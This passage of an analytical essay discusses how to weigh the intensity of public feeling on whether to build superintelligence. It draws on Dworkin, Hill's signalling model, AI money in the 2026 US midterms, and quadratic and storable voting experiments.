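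A parent's fear for a child is also an external preference, since it concerns somebody else's life. Leaving it out would discard one of the most common reasons for caring about extinction. The defence for doing so is that the child's own interest in surviving already counts, so including the parent's fear would count it twice. That works only if the total includes the child's interest. Pollsters usually interview adults, and people who haven't been born yet can't answer, so a parent's worry may be the only way the interests of children and future people enter the total.

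Dworkin still says that citizens may campaign and vote for what they think just. He gives the example of heterosexual liberals who supported repealing England's laws against homosexuality in the 1960s. Their case rested on justice, and it would have been as good if hardly anyone had agreed with them. He also thinks throwing out a vote is worse than ignoring a preference, because a person who gives their one vote to Sarah's cause has no other vote to use.

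So the monk should have a full vote and every chance to persuade people, but I don't think the monk should get a second vote for holding a conviction strongly. Governments usually accommodate strong convictions by granting exemptions, as many do for pacifists who refuse to fight. An exemption protects pacifists without giving them more say over whether the country goes to war. Unfortunately, nobody can exempt the monk from living in a world with superintelligence.

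### One per cent and twenty per cent

Two people with the same thing to lose can differ in how strongly they feel because they disagree about the risk. Suppose both value their lives equally and give being killed by superintelligence a value of −100. If one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%, their expected losses are 1 (0.01 × 100) and 20 (0.20 × 100), a twentyfold difference.

Suppose they also agree that superintelligence would be worth 5 to each of them if it went well. A person who puts the risk of death at *p* then expects to gain

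(1 − *p*) × 5 − *p* × 100

from building it. At 1% this comes to 3.95, so that person is a mild supporter. At 20% it comes to −16, so the other is a strong opponent who seems to care about four times as much. They would agree completely if they accepted the same estimate, since both would favour building at any risk below about 4.8% and oppose it at any risk above that.

If the hundred-citizen example has 60 people like the supporter and 40 like the opponent, the weighted count is 640 to 237 against building. Everyone has the same stake, and the entire gap comes from a disputed fact, but the count makes the minority appear to have more at stake.

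When everyone has the same values, adding up intensities always gives the same result as averaging the risk estimates. The average here is 8.6%, above the 4.8% threshold, so the weighted count goes against building. The count is then a poll about the probability of disaster, in which a guess from someone who has only just heard of superintelligence counts as much as an estimate from someone who has studied it for ten years. The problem is worse when people's values differ, because a guess from someone with three times as much to lose counts three times as much, even though having more to lose doesn't make anyone a better forecaster.

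*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a cleaner method, in which people's probabilities and values are combined separately. A government using it would settle on one estimate of the risk and one of how much people would gain or lose in each outcome, then multiply them. It would still have to decide whose estimates to trust, but it would do so openly.

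### Do the people who care most know most?

Perhaps the engineer is worried because they know more. If concern generally came from knowledge, giving concerned people extra weight would be a rough way of listening to experts.

There is some evidence that people remember more about issues they care about. In *Attitude Importance and the Accumulation of Attitude-Relevant Knowledge in Memory* (2005), Allyson Holbrook, Jon Krosnick and their colleagues found that viewers of presidential debates better remembered what the candidates had said about issues that mattered to them personally. Their laboratory experiments suggested that this is because people look for information about those issues and think about it more. When the experimenters prevented them from doing so, the memory advantage disappeared.

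Other research suggests that issue publics are less expert. Vincent Price and John Zaller (1993), in *Who Gets the News?*, found that general political knowledge best predicted whether Americans recalled recent news stories. On that evidence, people who are well informed about one issue are often well informed about politics generally, rather than specialists in that issue.

Strong opponents of a technology sometimes know less than other people about the relevant science. Philip Fernbach and colleagues studied attitudes to genetically modified food in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019). People with more extreme opposition and concern scored lower on a test of science and genetics but rated their own understanding higher. The researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, so it may not hold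 for superintelligence.

Remembering what a candidate said is also much easier than estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. People who work on AI full-time disagree about that chance by much more than a factor of 20. Knowledge and concern are probably somewhat correlated, but too weakly for a pollster to use one as a measure of the other.

### An informed minority with shares

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, are the best recent example of people who both know the subject and care about it. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI advancing beyond "our ability to understand or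 control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

These people have information that the public lacks, because their work gives them experience with AI that a voter can't get from just using a chatbot. In a comment on the statement, Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities.

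They also have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, as Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Share sales have already brought its staff more than $9 billion, according to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*.

If a slowdown would make those shares less valuable, the signatories were speaking against their own interests, which makes them more believable. Critics instead suspect the companies of wanting regulation that shuts out competitors, or of advertising how powerful their products are. O'Callahan (2026) rejects both charges in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. O'Callahan signed the statement and believes that every signatory they know is sincere.

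That may well be true, but sincere people can still find it easier to support something that suits their employer. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also asked little of the companies. They didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause". A coordinated slowdown would bind competitors too, so it might do little harm to any one company's position.

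I therefore treat the statement as good evidence that the insiders who signed find the pace alarming, and much weaker evidence that they would give up money to slow it. It doesn't show what most insiders think. OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees, so most people at these companies didn't sign. Some of them may disagree with the statement, and others may not have got round to signing.

Extra votes would be a poor way to use what the signatories know. Even if all 1,200 could vote in the United States and each vote counted 100 times, they would have the weight of 120,000 voters out of about 150 million. Persuading 1% of those voters would shift 1.5 million votes, more than ten times as many. Extra votes would also give more weight to the signatories' interests as shareholders and to their moral views, on which they have no special expertise. Testimony lets everyone else use the signatories'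 knowledge and allow for their interests.

### Leaving the facts to scientists

The Statement on Superintelligence seems to offer a neater solution, because it requires scientific consensus on safety separately from public buy-in. Scientists would agree on how large the risk is, and the public would then judge whether it wanted superintelligence at that risk. This would end the dispute in the worked example, because all 100 citizens would favour building if everyone accepted the 1% estimate, and all 100 would oppose it if everyone accepted the 20% estimate.

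Calling something "safe" is partly a value judgment. Suppose scientists agreed that superintelligence had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8 million deaths. Some people would call this safe enough for a technology that could cure most diseases, and others would call it monstrous. Scientists have no special authority to choose between these views, so they should publish their risk estimate as well as their verdict on safety.

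They might also agree only on a range. If the range were 0.1% to 5%, the citizens in the example would favour building at 0.1% and oppose it at 5%. How cautious to be when experts can't narrow the range is partly a matter of values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), a theory paper, presents a formal version of this difficulty. It proves that one principle for respecting unanimous views can conflict with respecting people's tastes, even when everyone accepts the same set of possible probabilities.

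Some citizens won't believe the scientists. Someone who still puts the risk at 20% after a consensus forms around 0.1% is probably wrong but should keep their vote, because an official with the power to discard mistaken votes would be more dangerous than the mistakes. This is another reason to prefer a headcount, since a count weighted by intensity would give that mistake several votes instead of one.

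The scientists who know the most about superintelligence may work for the companies that want to build it. A consensus that depended heavily on people with millions of dollars in AI shares would deserve some suspicion, especially just before a stock market listing.

Even complete agreement on safety would leave many factual questions open. Computer scientists can't say who will own superintelligence, whether a government will use it against its citizens, or what will happen to wages. The translator's opposition reflects an interest, but it also depends on a forecast about the labour market. Anyone deciding whether they want superintelligence has to make guesses like these, so the public can't limit itself to questions about values.

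Mistaken guesses can produce agreement as well as conflict. Suppose superintelligence is perfectly safe, but whichever of the United States and China builds it first will dominate the other. People in each country value winning at 1 and losing at −2, and each public is 90% sure that its side will win. Both expect to gain 0.7 from a race (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2), so both support one. But a country gains on average only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds, which can't be true of both countries.

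Economists call this spurious unanimity. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to treating agreement as binding on society whether or not people share their reasons for it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a stricter test. They argue that incompatible beliefs, unlike different tastes, mean somebody may be mistaken, so they require that everyone would still want the deal under some single set of beliefs. The race fails this test. A poll in the two countries would find overwhelming support for building superintelligence, and it would reveal the problem only if it asked people who they thought would win.

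## How intense minorities show their strength and win in elections

Every ballot counts once, but how strongly voters feel still affects who wins and what they promise. A candidate who only wants to win must consider how many votes a policy would change, and people who care about a policy are more likely to change their vote over it. In case (a), with 60 mild supporters of building superintelligence and 40 strong opponents, a promise to keep the prohibition might lose a candidate 3 of the 60 and gain 8 of the 40. The candidate should then make the promise, even though most voters disagree with it.

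### Two candidates and three voters

Hill turns this reasoning into a game with two candidates and three voters. When we apply the game to case (a), two of the voters want superintelligence built and the third wants it prohibited. Everybody knows which policy each voter wants, but only the voters themselves know how much they care. Getting the preferred policy is worth 1 to a mild voter and *H* to an intense one, where *H* is above 2. Each voter has a probability *q* of being intense, and everybody knows *q*.

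The game then runs as follows:

1. Each voter privately learns whether they are mild or intense.
2. Each voter decides whether to take a costly political action, such as donating money or giving up weekends to canvass.
3. Both candidates see who acted, and each commits to a policy.
4. The voters vote. They lean towards a candidate who offers their preferred policy, but chance events such as a scandal also affect their choice.

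The action does not directly affect the election. It is purely a costly signal, meaning that it shows strong concern because people with weak concern would find it too burdensome to take.

Suppose *H* is 3 and the candidates have learned that both supporters of building are mild and the opponent is intense. With the amount of chance in one of Hill's examples, a mild voter has a 55% probability of choosing a candidate who offers their policy over one who doesn't, and an intense voter has a 65% probability. If candidate A promises prohibition and candidate B promises building, A can expect 0.45 votes from each supporter and 0.65 from the opponent, or 1.55 of the 3 votes. B can expect only 1.45, so B does better by promising prohibition too, which leaves both candidates opposing the majority.

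In general, the candidates side with the minority voter when that voter's intensity equals or exceeds the combined intensity of the other two. This is the weighted count from the hundred-citizen example, except that no official has to carry it out. A two-to-one majority has a break-even ratio of 2, so *H* has to be above 2 for the minority ever to win.

### Who acts and who stays silent

Candidates can't simply ask voters how strongly they oppose superintelligence, because mild opponents would like to seem intense. Hill describes three equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

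In the minority-only equilibrium, only the minority voter ever acts, and only when intense. Acting has to lower the voter's payoff by at least 1, because a mild opponent would accept a smaller loss to get a policy worth 1. Hill finds this equilibrium only when *q* is below about 0.29, because if intense voters were more common, candidates would suspect that a majority voter who did not act was intense too.

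In the separating equilibrium, all intense voters on both sides act, and no mild voters do. Candidates choose the minority's policy only if the minority voter acts and neither majority voter does. This pattern can hold over a much wider range of *q*, and voters give up less by acting.

In the asymmetric equilibrium, one majority voter acts when intense and the other never acts, so candidates must guess how much the silent one cares. Hill places this pattern where *q* is above one half. If *H* is only 3, the pattern can't arise there, because the silent voter's expected intensity would be above 2. Adding at least 1 for the other majority voter gives a total above the minority's 3, so the candidates would side with the majority. With a high enough *H*, the pattern is possible, and some citizens who care a great deal take no visible action.

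### When high intensity is 3

In the separating equilibrium with *H* = 3 and *q* = 0.4, an opponent who acts gets the prohibition only if both supporters are mild, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Acting is therefore worth 0.36 to a mild opponent, so the smallest cost that deters a mild opponent from acting is also 0.36.

| Voter | Expected result of acting | Expected result of staying silent |
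|---|---|---|
| Mild opponent | 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 | 0 |
| Intense opponent | 1.08 − 0.36 = 0.72 | 0 |
| Mild supporter | 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Intense supporter | 3 − 0.36 = 2.64 | 2.28 |

A silent supporter still gets their way 76% of the time, either because the other supporter acts or because nobody does. That is enough to keep a mild supporter silent, but not an intense one. The mild opponent gains nothing either way and stays silent.

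Candidates choose the prohibition in 14.4% of cases (0.4 × 0.36). In those cases, the opponent gains 3 and the supporters lose 2 between them, so total welfare rises by 1, or by 0.144 on average across all cases. But each of the three voters has a 40% chance of giving up 0.36 to signal, for an average total loss of 0.432. So although the signals lead candidates to the policy with the higher total, voters lose three times as much by signalling as they gain from the change in policy.

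If *H* is 6, each change of policy is worth 4 instead of 1, so the average gain is 0.576, more than the same cost of 0.432. Hill proves that signalling raises expected total welfare only when *H* is above 5. By the algebra in the proof, the threshold is higher than 5 if more than half of voters are intense, and it is 9 when *q* is 0.7.

These are gains in total welfare, and signalling always leaves the majority worse off. The model may overstate the loss from some signals, since a donation becomes someone else's income, whereas nobody gains from the time a protester gives up.

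### The evidence for the model

In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), Hill looks for these patterns in American politics. The chapter on embryonic stem cell research measures intensity by whether survey respondents chose a "strongly" answer. Other chapters use political actions that take time, effort or money, or answers to the "most important problem" question. The results broadly support the idea that politicians sometimes side with a smaller group that cares more.

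Reviewers of the book found the model sound but doubted how well it fits real elections. One problem is measurement. The book blurs intensity with salience, and emailing a senator requires much less of a person than making a large donation. If researchers can choose among such measures, they can fairly easily explain a majority's loss afterwards, but predicting it is harder.

The model also assumes that candidates know which side everyone is on and have to discover how much people care. Real candidates often misjudge which side voters are on, partly because the people who contact them tend to agree with them. A politician who adopts a minority's position may therefore have mistaken it for the majority's. Hill answered that candidates who knew everything about voters would still side with a sufficiently intense minority. That is true in the model, but it doesn't show how often real candidates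 do this. Majorities also lose for reasons unrelated to intensity, such as how electoral districts divide them.

### Why small groups find it easier to act

The three-voter game leaves out the free-rider problem that any large group faces. One opponent among 40 million can stay at home and still benefit from a prohibition that the others win, so even people who care intensely have a reason to leave the work to someone else. Hill deals with this by assuming that candidates regard a group as intense only if every member acts. That assumption works for three voters, but no movement of millions could meet it.

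The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain, even when the large group has more at stake in total. Suppose a law would earn each of five AI companies $1 billion and cost each of 200 million people $50. The companies would gain $5 billion and the public would lose $10 billion. Any one of the companies could profitably spend $20 million lobbying for the law, but no member of the public would sensibly spend more than $50 to stop it.

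A quiet public may still care about an issue. Large groups do sometimes mobilise, for example when a union offers its members other benefits or when people enjoy protesting together, but how active they are then partly reflects how well organised they already were.

The political scientist LaGina Gause is more hopeful about people with few resources. A cleaner who loses a day's pay to attend a protest gives up more than a salaried professional who takes an afternoon off. Legislators can infer that the cleaner cares more, so the same protest is more informative when poorer people hold it. Gause also found that legislators' behaviour after protests favours low-resource groups. But protest helps only those who manage to take part. Someone who would lose their job for missing a shift may care as much as the cleaner but not attend.

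### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US elections were the first general-election test of the AI industry's political spending. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. The rival Public First network wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

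Published totals differ. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $72.3 million as of 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from pro-safety and populist groups. Filings due on 3 December could change both figures.

By Gage's figures, the groups that wanted tighter rules outspent those that wanted looser ones. That complicates case (b), where the passionate or well-funded side wants to build. But the $44.4 million doesn't measure public feeling, because much of the pro-safety side's backing also comes from an AI company and its staff. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First but barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

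The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Neither network got what it wanted, and voters did not have a clear choice between more regulation and less.

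In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races that Gage lists. One was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Gage describes the record of two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, as 11 for 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. They opposed ten different candidates, all of whom lost.

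These results coincided with a Democratic landslide. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, counts 256 House seats for the Democrats and 169 for the Republicans. Public First backed candidates in both parties. The Democrats on Gage's list won and the Republicans mostly lost, so party probably mattered much more than AI money. Nine of the ten defeated populist targets were also Republicans. A swing to the Democrats can't easily explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

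Many of the advertisements were not about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A voter who responded to either ad was expressing a view about Donald Trump's movement.

### What candidates thought would win votes

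Candidates' own campaigns are better evidence for Hill's theory, because they show what candidates believed would win votes. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. It had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against the industry and openly wanted Democrats to win, so its explanation of why they won is less trustworthy than its advertising figures.

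Candidates ran these advertisements even though hardly any voters named AI as their top issue. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, gave much the same explanation as Hill, describing politics as "stitching together intense voters". *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes this remark and compares AI with gun safety and abortion, where single-issue voters can swing elections even when there are few of them.

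A simpler explanation is that the candidates had found a new way to talk about what most voters already cared about, and that no intense minority kept a majority from getting what it wanted. According to Tech Oversight Project, the most common advertisements tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A candidate who attacks a data centre over electricity bills is appealing to everyone who pays them.

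Opinions vary on how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that voter opposition to data centres "helped shape key races". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter *Transformer*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, add that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy. Hashim's more modest claim is easier to believe, given the size of the swing. Gage reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. This is some evidence against Hashim's claim, but people can call many factors major when a pollster names them.

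AI may affect policy more than it affected votes. WilmerHale expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, after candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim thinks members of Congress will now be less afraid of the AI industry's super PACs. If so, legislators are using the election to revise their beliefs about who cares enough to punish them, roughly as candidates do in the model.

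### Data centres and pause campaigns

Local votes on data centres had the clearest results. Stan reports that voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) mentions Edgewater, Florida, which wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, which put financial and operational limits on large data centres seeking tax breaks.

A ballot measure counts every vote equally, so these results show which side most local voters were on. Intensity shows in the earlier work of campaigning, such as gathering signatures and attending council meetings, but the vote totals don't show who did that work. In these places, the committed campaigners also had majority support. That resembles the separating equilibrium, in which majority voters who care intensely make the effort to show it and candidates have no reason to abandon them.

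Campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI are closer to the subject of superintelligence, but much smaller. Signing the Statement on Superintelligence takes a minute, so a signature shows only that someone cares at least a little. At the other extreme, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025 to demand that it stop its race to build more powerful AI. His strike clearly showed how strongly he felt, but he is only one citizen.

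*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee in a major Senate race in Michigan, also called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, lost despite about $1 million from a pro-AI group. The race shows that a candidate could take this position and still win in a good year for Democrats, but not that the position gained votes.

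### What a $25 million donation reveals

Donations are the easiest political action to count but probably the worst guide to intensity. Economists often assume that losing 1% of their wealth hurts a rich person and a poorer person equally. Under that assumption, a $25 million donation from someone with $2.5 billion is as great a sacrifice as a $500 donation from someone with $50,000. It would take 50,000 of the smaller donations to match the larger one, so counting dollars would give one person's concern as much weight as that of all 50,000 smaller donors combined.

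Hill anticipates this objection. In the model, the strength of a signal depends on how great a sacrifice it is for the sender, so a billionaire has to give far more than a poor voter to send the same signal. Candidates could therefore discount large donations, just as the legislators in Gause's work pay more attention to poorer protesters.

That answer works only if candidates treat donations purely as information. In the model, donations don't affect the election, but real donations pay for advertising. A candidate facing a well-funded opponent can't ignore the money just because the donor will hardly miss it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few individuals gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. The organisation campaigns for limits on political money, and its total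 includes donors who disagree about regulation, but the money still came from a tiny number of people and companies.

A donation can also be an investment. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Someone who owns 1% of either company has about $10 billion in shares. If a favourable law raised the share price by 1%, that person would gain about $100 million, four times as much as a $25 million donation. They could make the donation without feeling strongly about superintelligence, or even while slightly afraid of it.

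Large donors may also be less committed than they look. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, which suggests he was more willing to spend the money than to face his colleagues' disapproval. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

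### Using political action to judge buy-in

The most informative action for judging public buy-in is one that many ordinary people take at great personal sacrifice. If 2 million people each lost a week's pay to protest against superintelligence, nobody could reasonably call the opposition mild, whatever the survey results were. The number of people and the size of each person's sacrifice both matter, and a combined total of dollars or hours doesn't distinguish a movement from a rich donor.

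Silence is much harder to interpret. In the minority-only equilibrium, majority voters stay quiet even when they care intensely, because they expect to win anyway. Defenders of a prohibition would be in that position while it was in force, so comparing the two sides' activity would understate the defenders' concern, as would the "most important problem" question. An official would learn more from how the defenders responded once repeal looked likely.

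Some people can't show how strongly they feel by donating, voting or striking. US law forbids most foreigners from donating to American campaigns, although superintelligence built in California would affect them too. Children can't vote, and people in insecure work often can't afford to strike.

If an official announced in advance that protests and donations would decide the matter, they would also become less reliable signs of how much people cared. Both sides would spend more to look intense, and groups that were already rich or organised would find this easiest. In case (b), millions of dollars from AI companies would then be no reason to override a majority that wanted to keep the prohibition. In case (a), a large movement of ordinary opponents who made large sacrifices would be a good reason to doubt that a 60 to 40 vote showed strong buy-in, but it still couldn't establish whether the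 opponents cared more than 1.5 times as much as the other side.

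## Voting rules that let people put more votes on what they care about

Protests and donations favour people with time or money to spare. Some economists have proposed a fairer way to show how strongly people feel, in which everyone gets the same number of votes to divide among several issues. People who care a lot about superintelligence can put extra votes on it, but then have fewer left for health care or taxes.

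### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is the best-known rule of this kind. Each voter gets a stock of credits to spend on votes for or against each proposal. Casting *n* votes on one proposal uses *n*² credits.

| Votes on one proposal | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Someone with 100 credits could cast 10 votes on superintelligence and none on anything else, or 5 votes on each of four proposals.

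The rising price gives voters a reason to be honest about how much they care. Suppose a voter would give up *u* credits to get one outcome instead of the other, and each extra vote has a probability *p* of changing the result. Buying *v* votes then brings an expected gain of *p* × *u* × *v* and costs *v*² credits. If voters can buy fractions of a vote, the price of a little more voting power is 2*v* per vote, which is the derivative of *v*². The voter should stop buying when that price equals the expected benefit of one more vote:

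2*v* = *p* × *u*, so *v* = *pu*/2

If *p* is the same for everyone, a person who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes.

In the hundred-citizen example, let *u* be 20 for each of the 60 supporters of building superintelligence and 40 for each of the 40 opponents, and let *p* be 1 in 10 to keep the numbers simple. Each supporter buys 1 vote and each opponent buys 2, so the opponents win by 80 to 60. An opponent who tried to exaggerate by buying a third vote would spend 5 more credits for an expected gain of only 4. The result matches the weighted count, but no official has to judge how much anyone cares. The opponents spend 160 credits between them, against the supporters' 60, so they have less influence over everything else.

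Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price always has this effect. If *v* votes cost *v*³ credits, an opponent who cares twice as much buys only 1.41 times as many votes, and the opponents lose 60 to 57 despite caring more in total. If the price is *v* to the power of 1.5, small differences in concern count for too much. Opponents who cared only 1.4 times as much as supporters would win 78 to 60, although their total concern would be 56 against the supporters' 60. As the exponent approaches 1, the most intense voter alone decides the outcome. As it becomes very large, everyone buys about one vote, so the result is a headcount.

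### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on several assumptions. Voters face many decisions, each "sufficiently inconsequential" that the value of credits for the other decisions stays steady. Society considers the distribution of credits fair, for example because everyone gets the same number. All voters agree on *p* and buy votes only to affect the outcome.

Even in theory, *p* isn't quite the same for everyone. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) find that fully strategic voters differ in their chances of changing the result. The rule still becomes efficient as the electorate grows, with losses that usually shrink in inverse proportion to the number of voters. But this result assumes that people's preferences are independent of each other, and members of a party or a church influence one another.

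Another difficulty is that *p* is tiny in a national vote. If 150 million people took part, a voter who cared only about affecting the result would buy almost nothing. People would buy votes out of duty, anger or loyalty instead, and those motives may not be proportional to what they stand to gain or lose.

### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler rule, storable votes, in 2005. Voters can save votes from issues they care little about and use them on issues they care about more, with no penalty for concentrating them. In a version for large electorates, everyone casts one ordinary vote on each issue and adds one bonus vote on an issue of their choice. If the opponents in case (a) all put their bonus votes on superintelligence and the supporters use theirs elsewhere, the opponents again win by 80 to 60.

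Lalley and Weyl object that letting people concentrate votes without a penalty gives power to whoever feels most strongly. The version with one bonus vote largely avoids this, because nobody can cast more than two votes on an issue, so a minority of less than a third can never win, however strongly its members feel. In case (b), the 5 supporters of building would have at most 10 votes against the majority's 64.

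The rule is also fairly easy to use. In laboratory experiments by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, people cast more votes on the decisions that mattered more to them. They didn't follow the theoretical strategies exactly, but the group's gains were very close to the predicted level.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both rules on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them to vote on four proposals that might appear on the state's November ballot. The proposals concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants then divided 100 points among the four by how important each was to them.

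The researchers randomly gave about half the participants one bonus vote. The rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted 1.2 each, two weighted 1.5 each, or one weighted 2. As an incentive, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposal that passed.

Neither rule changed any of the four results. The immigration proposal was the closest, failing by 136 to 130 in a headcount and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. To estimate how often the rules would disagree with a headcount, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group of participants. On average, a minority won at least one proposal in 35% of the simulations with storable votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting.

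They judged the results by the importance points, on a scale where 0% is no better than a coin toss and 100% means the side with more points always wins. Storable votes scored 85%, against 71% for majority voting in the same group. Quadratic voting scored 98%, against 94% for majority voting in its group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Minorities also sometimes won when they shouldn't have. In simulations using the votes participants actually cast, total welfare was lower than under majority voting in 28% of the storable-votes runs and 36% of the quadratic-voting runs in which a minority won something.

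The experiment is encouraging but not a hard test of the problem that superintelligence poses. Majority voting already did well on these proposals, so a better rule had little to correct. The researchers also gave each person a fixed budget of 100 points, so they compared people's priorities while assuming that everyone cared the same amount in total.

### Quadratic voting in surveys

Pollsters can use the same method in surveys, where the votes don't decide anything. For *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues surveyed about 3,200 registered American voters on ten policies, including gun checks, abortion and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned people to answer on a seven-point scale, by quadratic voting with 100 credits, or by both in turn.

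People voting with credits revised their votes on about 35% of the proposals, compared with 8% for people using the scale, which suggests they may have thought harder. The credits also revealed differences between people whom the scale had grouped together. Among those who cast three or more votes for a policy, the ones who cast four or more were more likely to ask for information about how to take action on it.

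But asking for information takes only a click. Cavaillé and colleagues used more demanding tests in their comparison of survey methods, which began with 3,551 Americans in October 2018. Participants could donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups campaigning on guns or immigration, and some could later write to their senators about abortion or the minimum wage. Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than ordinary answers did. In the later tasks, the estimated relationship between quadratic votes and what people did was at least twice as strong as the one for ordinary answers. However, the sample was too small to establish that quadratic votes were a better predictor than ordinary answers combined with importance ratings.

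Both studies found drawbacks to quadratic voting. In the survey by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of people assigned to it dropped out, against 1% of the others. Quarfoot and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a proposal. They suspect that some people had a few credits left over and spent them on issues they had no view about. In a survey that included superintelligence, these leftover votes could make indifferent people look mildly interested.

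### Colorado's spending bills

Legislators in Colorado have used quadratic voting for real decisions. In spring 2019, more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for about $40 million, The Colorado Sun (2019) reported. The year before, each Democrat in the state House had received 15 votes to spread over 15 bills, which produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. Quadratic voting produced a clear order, with a bill on equal pay for women first. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023) describes a system in which each Democratic lawmaker got 100 credits.

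Party leaders treated the results as advice. They funded some low-ranked bills they considered essential, including an overhaul of the sales tax system. Two of the session's most significant proposals, one of which would legalise sports betting, also received fewer votes. Chris Hansen, the representative who introduced the method, thought colleagues had sensibly saved their credits because those proposals would go ahead anyway.

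The formula *v* = *pu*/2 predicts this. A voter who thinks an extra vote can't change the result buys none, however much the outcome matters to them. If a prohibition on superintelligence seemed secure, its defenders might buy few votes, just as they might not bother to protest.

It's hard to tell whether quadratic voting led to better spending. The state Senate asked its Democrats to rank their favourite bills instead, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger called this "more straightforward". Comparing the two chambers' lists doesn't show which method led to better spending, because House members mostly picked bills that had started in the House and may not have known many of the Senate's bills.

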